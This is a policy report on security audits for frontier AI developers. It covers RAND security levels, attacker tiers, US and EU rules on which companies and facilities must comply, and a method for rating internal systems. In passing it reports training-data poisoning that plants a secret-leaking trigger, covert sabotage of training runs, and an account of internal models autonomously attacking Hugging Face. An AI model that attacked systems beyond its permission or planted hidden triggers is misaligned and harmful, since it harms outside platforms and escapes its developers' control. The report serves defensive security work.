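# Security audits of frontier AI development: which systems to designate and how to monitor them

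## What is being protected, from whom, and what a security audit is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. A trained model is stored as files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model. Foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and disgruntled employees have reasons to copy those files, tamper with them or make them unusable, and the developer's own AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) can now do some of these things. A security audit is an examination, by people independent of the company, of whether its defences meet a stated standard or claim.

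Many systems and several outside firms handle a model before a customer uses it, so an auditor who inspects only the server with the finished weights will miss most of the routes an attacker could use.

### From raw data to a released model

The example developer is a hypothetical company that trains on rented machines. Its model has one trillion parameters (learned numbers) and is closed, meaning that customers can use it but never receive the weights.

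Development starts with text, images and code to train on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, points out that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have little exclusive control over it. The example developer's data pipeline (the systems that collect, filter, label and deliver training data) therefore begins outside the company, with website owners, data vendors and the contractors who label or grade examples.

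The data then go to a training cluster, which consists of linked AI chips, storage, a network and the software that manages them. A cloud or data-centre operator runs the building and the machines. Chip designers and network-equipment makers supply the hardware, and volunteers and other firms wrote much of the open-source software that runs on it. During training, the cluster saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a crash without starting over. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the example developer's weights takes up about two terabytes, and many copies soon accumulate.

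Researchers take some of those checkpoints into a separate research environment, where they fine-tune them (train them further on smaller, chosen datasets) and test them. Outside evaluators may get access at this stage too. Then employees start using the model, often well before any customer does. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay of 2026, lists the kinds of model that a company may run only for itself:

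- models built for internal work, such as AI research or watching other models for signs of misbehaviour
- "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for use in evaluations and research
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour
- versions with extra ability, or fewer refusals, in fields such as hacking and biology.

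Some of these are more dangerous than anything on the market, and the essay warns that a few may never be evaluated because nobody intends to release them.

A developer can release a model in several ways. Customers may send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. With on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model on its own machines, so the weights must be transferred to them. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies. RAND designed its defences around five environments: training, research, internal deployment, public API and on-premises deployment. Real companies are less orderly. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops, though she expected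 this to become less common. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who work on defences against the strongest states.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make a model better, have no fixed place in this sequence. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so an engineer can take one out of the building without accessing any files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates their value by reporting that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

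### Disclosure, alteration and loss of service

Security specialists sort harms by what happens to the asset. Someone may read or copy it, change it, or make it unavailable, and a defence against one of these can be useless against another.

Most of the literature focuses on harm from disclosure, with stolen weights as the standard example. RAND put the cost of training at a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the model's structure, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart noted, and the owner cannot retrieve the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable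 models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Alteration includes sabotaging a training run. Suppose an intruder gets permission to write to the example developer's data pipeline and corrupts a small share of the training data. Nothing is stolen, but the company pays for months of computing, ends up with a weaker model, and may well blame its own researchers. Thiergart argued that such covert sabotage is very hard to detect, and that the motive for it grows as rivals catch up, because a state with comparable models gains less from theft and more from slowing the other side down. Alteration can also prepare for a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data so that the finished model reveals secrets when a trigger appears.

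Loss of service would occur if the intruder instead wiped the cluster's management software and the recent checkpoints. The chips would stand idle and the training run would stop. The harm depends almost entirely on how fast the company can recover, and Thiergart did not claim to know whether a developer hit at a critical moment would need days, weeks or months. Preventing theft can conflict with maintaining service, since deleting spare checkpoints leaves less to steal but also less to restore from. RAND's highest level of defence clearly favours preventing theft, and forbids staff to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent production fault.

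### The attackers, and the scale that ranks them

RAND's 2024 report ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences by security level (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is meant to stop attackers at the capacity level with the same number. The resources in the table are those RAND assumed for a single operation against a single target.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Matching defence |
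|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure; no access to the target | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
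| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state powers such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

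The rows describe operations, so a single country can appear in more than one row. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they mount only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how highly a foreign government prioritizes it as a target.

The assurances also get weaker towards the bottom of the table. At SL1 the defence "can likely" stop the attacker, but at SL5 RAND says only that one could plausibly claim this for most operations. Stopping most operations is little reassurance against an attacker who can try again. If a defence stopped nine attempts in ten, and the attempts were independent, an adversary who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

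RAND built the scale from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. An auditor can therefore expect most specialists to recognise what a finding of "SL2" means, but what "SL4" requires is much more contested.

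Even so, the 2024 scale is still the common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) takes its terms from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its definitions of attackers and levels unchanged, then added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, because a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

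RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left integrity and availability out of scope, which matters to anyone who wants to write the scale into a rule. An SL3 rating therefore covers a company's protection against disclosure but not its ability to resist sabotage or recover from an outage, although some of the same security measures help with these too.

The other gap is the developer's own AI. RAND's list of attackers includes only people and their organisations, but *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider. RAND's definitions can stretch to cover AI, because they describe each category of attacker as "comparable to" a certain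 number of people working for a certain length of time. A lone hacker with a strong AI model now belongs in a higher category than before, so the examples RAND gives for each category are out of date.

### What an audit answers that other checks do not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so ratings that outsiders compile from published policies do not qualify. A security audit covers only the information security part of this definition, which also includes misuse of models, unintended model behaviour and wider social effects.

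People use the word "audit" loosely for several other activities, so it helps to follow one control through all of them. A control is a single security measure that an auditor can check. The control here is that nobody at the example developer may copy weights out of storage unless a second person approves.

An auditor checks whether a defence exists and works as the company claims. If the defence is a rule that every copy needs a second approval, she reads the rule, checks the logs for that approval on a sample of last year's copies, and looks for ways around it, such as an administrator's account that the rule does not cover. She then gives an opinion supported by evidence.

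In a penetration test, a company hires skilled attackers to try to steal the model weights, within an agreed scope and usually over a few weeks. If they succeed, a vulnerability exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Auditors use the results as evidence, and RAND calls for such tests at security level SL2 and above.

Certification confirms that an organisation meets a published standard, usually after an audit. The certificate is useful only as far as the standard fits the asset being protected. A company could, for example, satisfy a general standard for office computing that never mentions model checkpoints.

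A model capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen. The company can use the results to decide how strong its security needs to be, but they don't show whether protections such as the two-person rule are in place. Brundage and colleagues add that such evaluations cannot replace an audit because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm without leaving the company.

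Readiness monitoring means continually measuring, between audits, whether defenders can detect, contain and recover from an attack. For example, a tester might try to make an unapproved copy of a dummy file at three in the morning and time how long it takes anyone to react. This monitoring is needed because AI companies change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want continuous automated checks alongside periodic deep ones, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

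They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. Of their four AI Assurance Levels, the lowest matches the best of current practice, and the upper two are not yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company. Several of the authors work for bodies that assess AI systems and have some professional interest in a larger role for assessors, but they go against that interest by acknowledging that an audit today still rests partly on trust.

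### Where the leading developers stand

Public evidence of the security level developers have reached consists of outside estimates and press reports. Thiergart said in May 2025 that no company states its level publicly. She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that the most advanced had perhaps begun some SL4 measures, and that some others were far behind.

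*Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies "broadly" at SL3 about a year later. This is also an estimate, but it rests partly on a company document. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes one measure from the SL4 list, a rule that only approved programs may run. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the network, but Anthropic enforces these in the network, while the SL4 list specifies enforcement in hardware.

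The same essay lists lapses at Anthropic that raise some doubt about SL3. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access. In March the company had exposed information about the model through a misconfigured publishing system and had mistakenly released source code for its Claude Code application. None of these lapses involved stolen weights, so they do not refute an SL3 rating for the weights themselves, but they suggest that the measures around the weights were uneven. An OC3 attacker would look for openings such as contractor access.

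The most recent estimate is slightly lower. The Financial Times reported in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has examined both companies' security, said on the record that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

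The estimates roughly agree, which is some evidence for them, but the people who make them may well talk to one another, and nobody has published the assessments behind the newspaper's figure. None of the estimates places a whole company at SL4, the level meant to protect against operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year.

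## Which developers and facilities a rule should cover

A government that wants developers to exceed SL3 first has to decide who must comply. The rule could cover an industry or certain kinds of models, companies or facilities. The choice matters because the example developer's cloud provider and some of its customers may also hold its weights.

### The sector: AI as critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and communications. A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the list. The new sector would include every organisation, facility and technology whose primary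 purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It would cover developers and their model weights, data centres, chip designers and factories, and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

The president would make the designation in a national security memorandum and name a lead agency for the sector. The group prefers the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would work with companies on standards and give priority to the most important firms. Designated sectors also get federal help, often free. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence.

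Designation alone would not oblige a developer to secure anything. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that a president cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties by executive order unless Congress has already granted the power. The same limit applies to a memorandum. Electricity and pipeline companies do have binding security rules, but regulators issue those under separate statutes. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation reflects this limit by also asking Congress to let the executive set security baselines and to have CISA develop enforceable standards.

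Incident reporting is a partial exception. The group argues that designation would bring AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. That act applies only to companies in a designated sector that also meet criteria CISA sets by regulation, and CISA's 2024 proposal relied largely on company size. Designation would therefore be one of two steps towards a duty to report attacks. Large developers might not need it, because they arguably belong to the information technology sector, which is already designated.

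The statutory definition also fits outages better than theft. It describes a training cluster that has stopped working, but stolen weights keep working for their owner, so an official who wanted to justify designation by the risk of theft would have to argue from what the thief might do next. The group's most concrete examples are about outages. It cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and warns that losing a specialised substation or transformer could stop a facility for months.

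### The model: Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The decision is based on how capable a model is at cyber operations, and the benchmarking process is classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

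A framework that officials wrote under the order and showed to selected companies in August excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The order itself does not exclude them. According to the unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and neither term is clearly defined. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

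The framework does contain some security terms. Axios reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employee access and detailed logs of who used them. But these terms apply only during the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A developer could keep a hacking model for internal use and never enter the process. Even if it submitted the model, the checkpoints would have spent months in storage before the review began. The order may work well for finding out what a new model can do, but its review comes too late to trigger a security audit.

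Secrecy makes this worse. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will be covered, and notes that export-control rules have long had public thresholds and classified assessment methods. Early notice is even more important for security than for testing, because a company cannot retroactively protect a finished training run. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside check. She proposes federally funded research centres as assessors.

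Companies may also feel some pressure to join a voluntary scheme. De Mooy describes how the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The company: revenue, spending and computing power

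A company threshold lets a developer work out its own status from its accounts and computing records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a bill with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but later amendments brought it close to California's revenue test. In May 2026, CNA reported, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to review the models of companies that either spend $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn $500 million from AI, and to deny federal contracts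 to those that fail.

The state laws are binding. A large developer in California must publish and follow a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. But the law lets the company choose the measures and sets no minimum comparable to SL3. Theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

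The European Union's AI Act uses a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In either case, the provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if it publishes the weights. Of the binding rules compared here, this one comes closest to covering everything an attacker would target, although regulators and auditors still have to decide much of what "adequate" means.

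Computing thresholds are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the example developer's model uses all of its one trillion parameters on every token, it crosses the European line after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the American line after about 17 trillion. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If this model used a tenth, 17 trillion tokens would barely reach the European line.

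De Mooy adds that developers can structure training to stay under a compute threshold, and that further training that uses little compute can change a model's capabilities without crossing it. Algorithmic progress also weakens a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, as it has in the past, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a first screen, to be combined with tests for dangerous capabilities and authority to update the criteria. A revenue criterion could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has sold anything.

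### The facility: the data centre, whoever rents it

A facility rule would bind whoever operates the data centre, regardless of the tenant. It suits physical threats at the site that the developer may have no authority over, such as sabotage of the power supply, technicians with physical access to the machines, or equipment used to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use.

The federal measures of 2026 on data-centre security were mostly cooperative. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could mean sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and have a CISA task force audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,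 Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November about Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. But that rule covers who may rent the machines, and an auditor would want to know how well the operator protects legitimate tenants.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires medium and large providers of cloud and data-centre services to manage security risks and report serious incidents. A company that runs a data centre only for its own use does not count as a data-centre provider under the directive, so an AI developer with its own data centre could fall outside that category, although it might qualify under another.

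### The four boundaries applied to four companies

Suppose the first company trains in a data centre it owns. The second is the example developer, which rents its cluster. The third publishes its weights. The fourth is a 30-person software firm that has licensed a copy of the example developer's weights and runs them on servers in its office. The table assumes that the first three exceed the state and European thresholds, that the government has adopted the sector proposal, and that a facility rule applies to all large AI data centres, including private ones. The company boundary has two rows because California and the EU draw it differently.

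| Boundary | Owns its data centre | Rents from a cloud | Publishes weights | Small firm with a licensed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector (proposed) | Reaches developer and building | Reaches developer, and cloud facilities built for AI | Reaches developer | Misses it, unless AI is its primary purpose |
| Model (Executive Order 14409) | Reaches the model if the developer volunteers | Same, with no duties for the cloud | Misses it under the August framework | Misses the firm, since the review precedes release |
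| Company (California) | Reaches developer | Reaches developer, misses cloud | Reaches developer, for unreleased weights | Misses it, since it trained nothing |
| Company (EU) | Reaches developer and building | Reaches developer, which must get its cloud to comply | Reaches developer | Misses it, unless it retrains the model heavily |
| Facility (hypothetical) | Reaches building, misses offices and laptops | Reaches cloud, misses developer's offices and laptops | Reaches training cluster | Misses it |

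The last column is the most worrying because the small firm holds the same two terabytes as the developer, and a thief would much rather attack 30 people than a company with a large security team. Raising or lowering the thresholds won't help much, because a model of this size can run on one or two servers, and a facility rule that covered those would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses. A better remedy is to apply the duty to whoever holds the weights, so that a covered developer may license copies only to customers who meet the same standard and accept inspection. Some hospitals and banks that want a local copy for privacy reasons would then be unable to have one, but that seems acceptable for the most capable models.

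When a developer rents computing hardware, it shares responsibility for security with the cloud company. The developer can require two people to approve any copying of model weights, but that rule binds only its own staff, and a cloud administrator with access to the hardware may be able to get around it. The EU makes the developer responsible for the infrastructure and leaves it to negotiate with the cloud company, which works only if the developer has some bargaining power. Regulating the cloud operator directly would be more reliable.

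Open-weight developers are a harder case. Exempting the published copies makes sense, but before publication the developer has unreleased checkpoints and a data pipeline, like any other developer. If an intruder plants a hidden behaviour during training, every later download will contain it. An American rule covering open-weight models would still leave out some important ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the voluntary framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

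Of the four boundaries, a company threshold based on training compute is the best starting point, because developers know in advance whether it applies to them and legislatures can attach binding duties to it. It needs to be supplemented with separate duties for data-centre operators and a condition that continues to apply to copies licensed to others. Sector designation would add little coverage, so the main reason to use it would be to improve coordination.

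### The dispute over a sector for AI

Supporters argue that a developer has commercial reasons to protect its own network but cannot see what foreign intelligence services are planning or whether they have already broken into a competitor. Under the proposal, the president would direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to the AI sector and share what they can with companies. A lead agency would also give developers a place to report what they find, which they seem to need. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that cuts and uncertainty at CISA had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

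Companies could get some of this without designation. CISA has discussed plans for an AI information-sharing centre, and Executive Order 14409 told officials, led by the Treasury, to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Legal protection may be more urgent. Designation would not replace the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that monitor threats and share information about them. In November the act was due to expire within weeks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

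Opponents expect agencies to fight over the new sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that naming any federal lead for AI security would set off a turf war, and the Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, answered that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross agency lines. But CISA has lost many staff, never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. It was also missing from the White House's new AI task force (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). The turf-war objection is weaker than it sounds, because agencies already overlap without a designation. The doubt about CISA's capacity is stronger, and a new title would not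 resolve it.

The breadth of the sector is a bigger problem. In 2024, officials declined to make space systems a separate sector, partly because space was already part of so many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that existing agencies regulate space, but no comparable authority governs AI. It also argues that poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel elsewhere. Yet its main argument for designation is that AI has become part of finance, energy, defence and government, which is similar to the reason officials gave for not making space a sector.

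The proposed sector also groups chip factories with companies that sell access to chatbots, although they need very different defences. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was instead shifting from broad sectors towards the "crown jewels", the specific systems adversaries are most likely to target, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The supporters' plan does include a shortlist of systemically important firms, but if that shortlist would provide most of the plan's benefit, officials could probably draw one up within the information technology sector.

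Another worry is that designation would favour the largest companies, though the evidence comes from related schemes. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the August framework covered, what its thresholds were or who its trusted partners were. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models for government safety reviews* (The Decoder) argues that the mandatory pre-release testing OpenAI has called for would favour large, well-funded firms. Free federal services would have the opposite effect, since they are worth most to companies that cannot afford their own. Much would depend on who sits on the bodies that write the standards. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* (SC Media) supports designation but insists that it must not become a "regulatory hammer" and should mainly help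 organisations plan for recovery. That kind of designation would place little burden on small developers, but it would give auditors nothing to enforce.

### The position in December 2026

The administration had announced no AI sector by early December. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), lists AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". The wording has no legal force, but it suggests that officials still think of them as two groups. Even without an AI sector, CISA's new strategy, described in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026), commits the agency to lead national analysis and coordination on securing new technologies, including superintelligence. In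 November, the White House task force discussed progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards with companies that develop, deploy, sell or license AI or supply substantial computing power for it, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. That description could fit all four companies in the table, but none would have to follow the standards.

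The midterm elections made binding federal rules more likely by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than it is. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

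## How to decide which systems inside a developer are security-critical

Once a rule covers a company, someone still has to decide which of its systems must meet the higher standard. A large developer runs hundreds of systems, and most of them, such as the one that books meeting rooms, would be of little use to a spy. The decision takes six steps:

1. List every system, and every copy of the things worth protecting.
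2. Rate the harm from disclosure, alteration and loss of each, from 0 to 3.
3. Trace which systems can read, change or authorise access to others, and pass the ratings along those paths.
4. Assign each system to a tier.
5. Record each exclusion and the reason for it.
6. Set the dates and events that trigger a review.

### The two tests in section 6601

American law offers a starting point for the list. Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which Congress passed in December 2025, directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The agency must identify the elements of AI development and its supply chain that meet either of two tests. An element qualifies if a hostile state's access to it would contribute to that state's own progress on advanced AI (the progress test), or would open a way to compromise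 the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems or their supply chains (the compromise test).

The example developer's weights pass both tests. An engineer's notes on a better training method pass only the progress test. The login system contains no AI secrets, but it passes the compromise test because whoever controls it can get into other systems.

Neither test measures how much an element matters, and the progress test is very easy to pass. Two earlier bills, the House's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) and the Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, covered only components that would "meaningfully contribute" to a rival's work. Congress dropped "meaningfully" from section 6601, so the section, read literally, would cover an engineer's rough notes on a failed experiment. The tests are therefore better for deciding which elements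 to list than for ranking them.

The bills also define the components in more detail. The House bill lists AI models and their key components, core insights about training, inference (running a trained model) and engineering, and other related information. A thief would want all of these, and the bill counts copying through a model's public interface as theft. The Senate bill covers sabotage, which the House bill does not, and its definition of the AI supply chain adds computing environments, training and test data, software frameworks and anything else necessary to train, manage or maintain an AI system. Under the House list, the example developer would designate its weights, code and research notes but could easily leave out its data pipeline and cluster management software, which the Senate list would include.

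The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum on AI in national security, has an even broader list. Its "AI technology stack" runs from chips and networks to applications, and includes security measures for AI models and systems, such as a login system. However, the memorandum is addressed to government agencies, and it lists whole layers of technology but gives no way to choose systems within them. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act has another component list, for AI that the Pentagon buys.

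The NSA does not appear to have published the section 6601 guidance by early December 2026. The law sets no deadline and allows a classified version, so the agency may have finished it and shared it only with selected companies. Its public work on AI that year dealt with other subjects:

- In May it gave advice on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*.
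- In September it joined an advisory on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes.
- In October it joined NIST, the standards institute, and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

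None of these would tell a developer which of its systems to designate, and the intelligence bills for 2027 may not either. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants to write the NSA's AI security centre into law and expand its role. The Senate version would add a three-year pilot for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers and a test-bed for outside researchers. But the summary in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) mentions no deadline for the guidance. In the meantime, a developer can ask the centre for help directly, since the White House memorandum directed the centre to partner with willing companies. The centre belongs to an NSA unit that already helps defence contractors, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

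### Listing systems and copies

The list should start with the things worth stealing or sabotaging, because a company's equipment register may not show what each machine holds. At the example developer, the team looks for every copy of the weights. Some are easy to find, such as those on the main storage system and the servers that handle customer requests. Others may be in backups, with outside evaluators, on a researcher's laptop or at the 30-person firm that licensed the model.

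Searching for two-terabyte files will miss some copies of the model. Engineers often compress a model by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which would shrink this one to about half a terabyte, and they may split it across many files. The team should therefore also check the records of what has left the main store and ask researchers where they work on the model.

The rented cluster needs special care because some of its management systems belong to the cloud operator. The developer can use a NIST draft, SP 800-239, as a checklist. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says the draft maps the main functions and components of an AI data centre, including access, management, computation and data storage. The operator is responsible for most of the draft's measures. Before rating any systems, the developer can go through the components with its cloud provider,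 write down who runs each one, and flag any that neither side claims.

The team also has to decide how much counts as one system. If the whole cloud account is one entry, everything in it will get the top rating, but listing every server separately would produce thousands of entries. A reasonable compromise is to group machines when the same people administer them and an intruder who took over one could easily take over the rest.

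### Rating the harm

A rating needs a written threshold, or two assessors will use the same number for different things. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a regulator might well choose others.

| Rating | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful to an attacker | No effect on models or security | Nobody would need it for months |
| 1 | Minor help, such as staff names | Errors that staff would notice and fix within days | Delay of days |
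| 2 | Results that save a rival weeks | Weeks of wasted work, or a wrong decision about a model | Work or customer service stops for weeks |
| 3 | A model near the frontier, or methods that save a rival months | Hidden behaviour in a released model, or a ruined training run | Training stops for over a month, or the company loses work it cannot recreate |

Assessors should assume that the defences and backups have failed. The auditor will check later whether they work, and a company that took them into account at this stage could rate its weights as harmless because it believed its own security was good. Assessors should also rate only what a system itself holds and does, and leave its power over other systems to the next step.

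The table applies the scale to eleven of the example developer's systems. The last column shows the rating after the team has traced access.

| System | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss | Highest | After tracing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store, with current checkpoints | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Servers that run the model for API customers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Research environment, where staff and AI agents test checkpoints | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
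| Archived checkpoints of last year's model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Code repository and experiment records | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Data pipeline | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cluster management software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Database of evaluation results | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Login system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| Device-management tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| Human-resources system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

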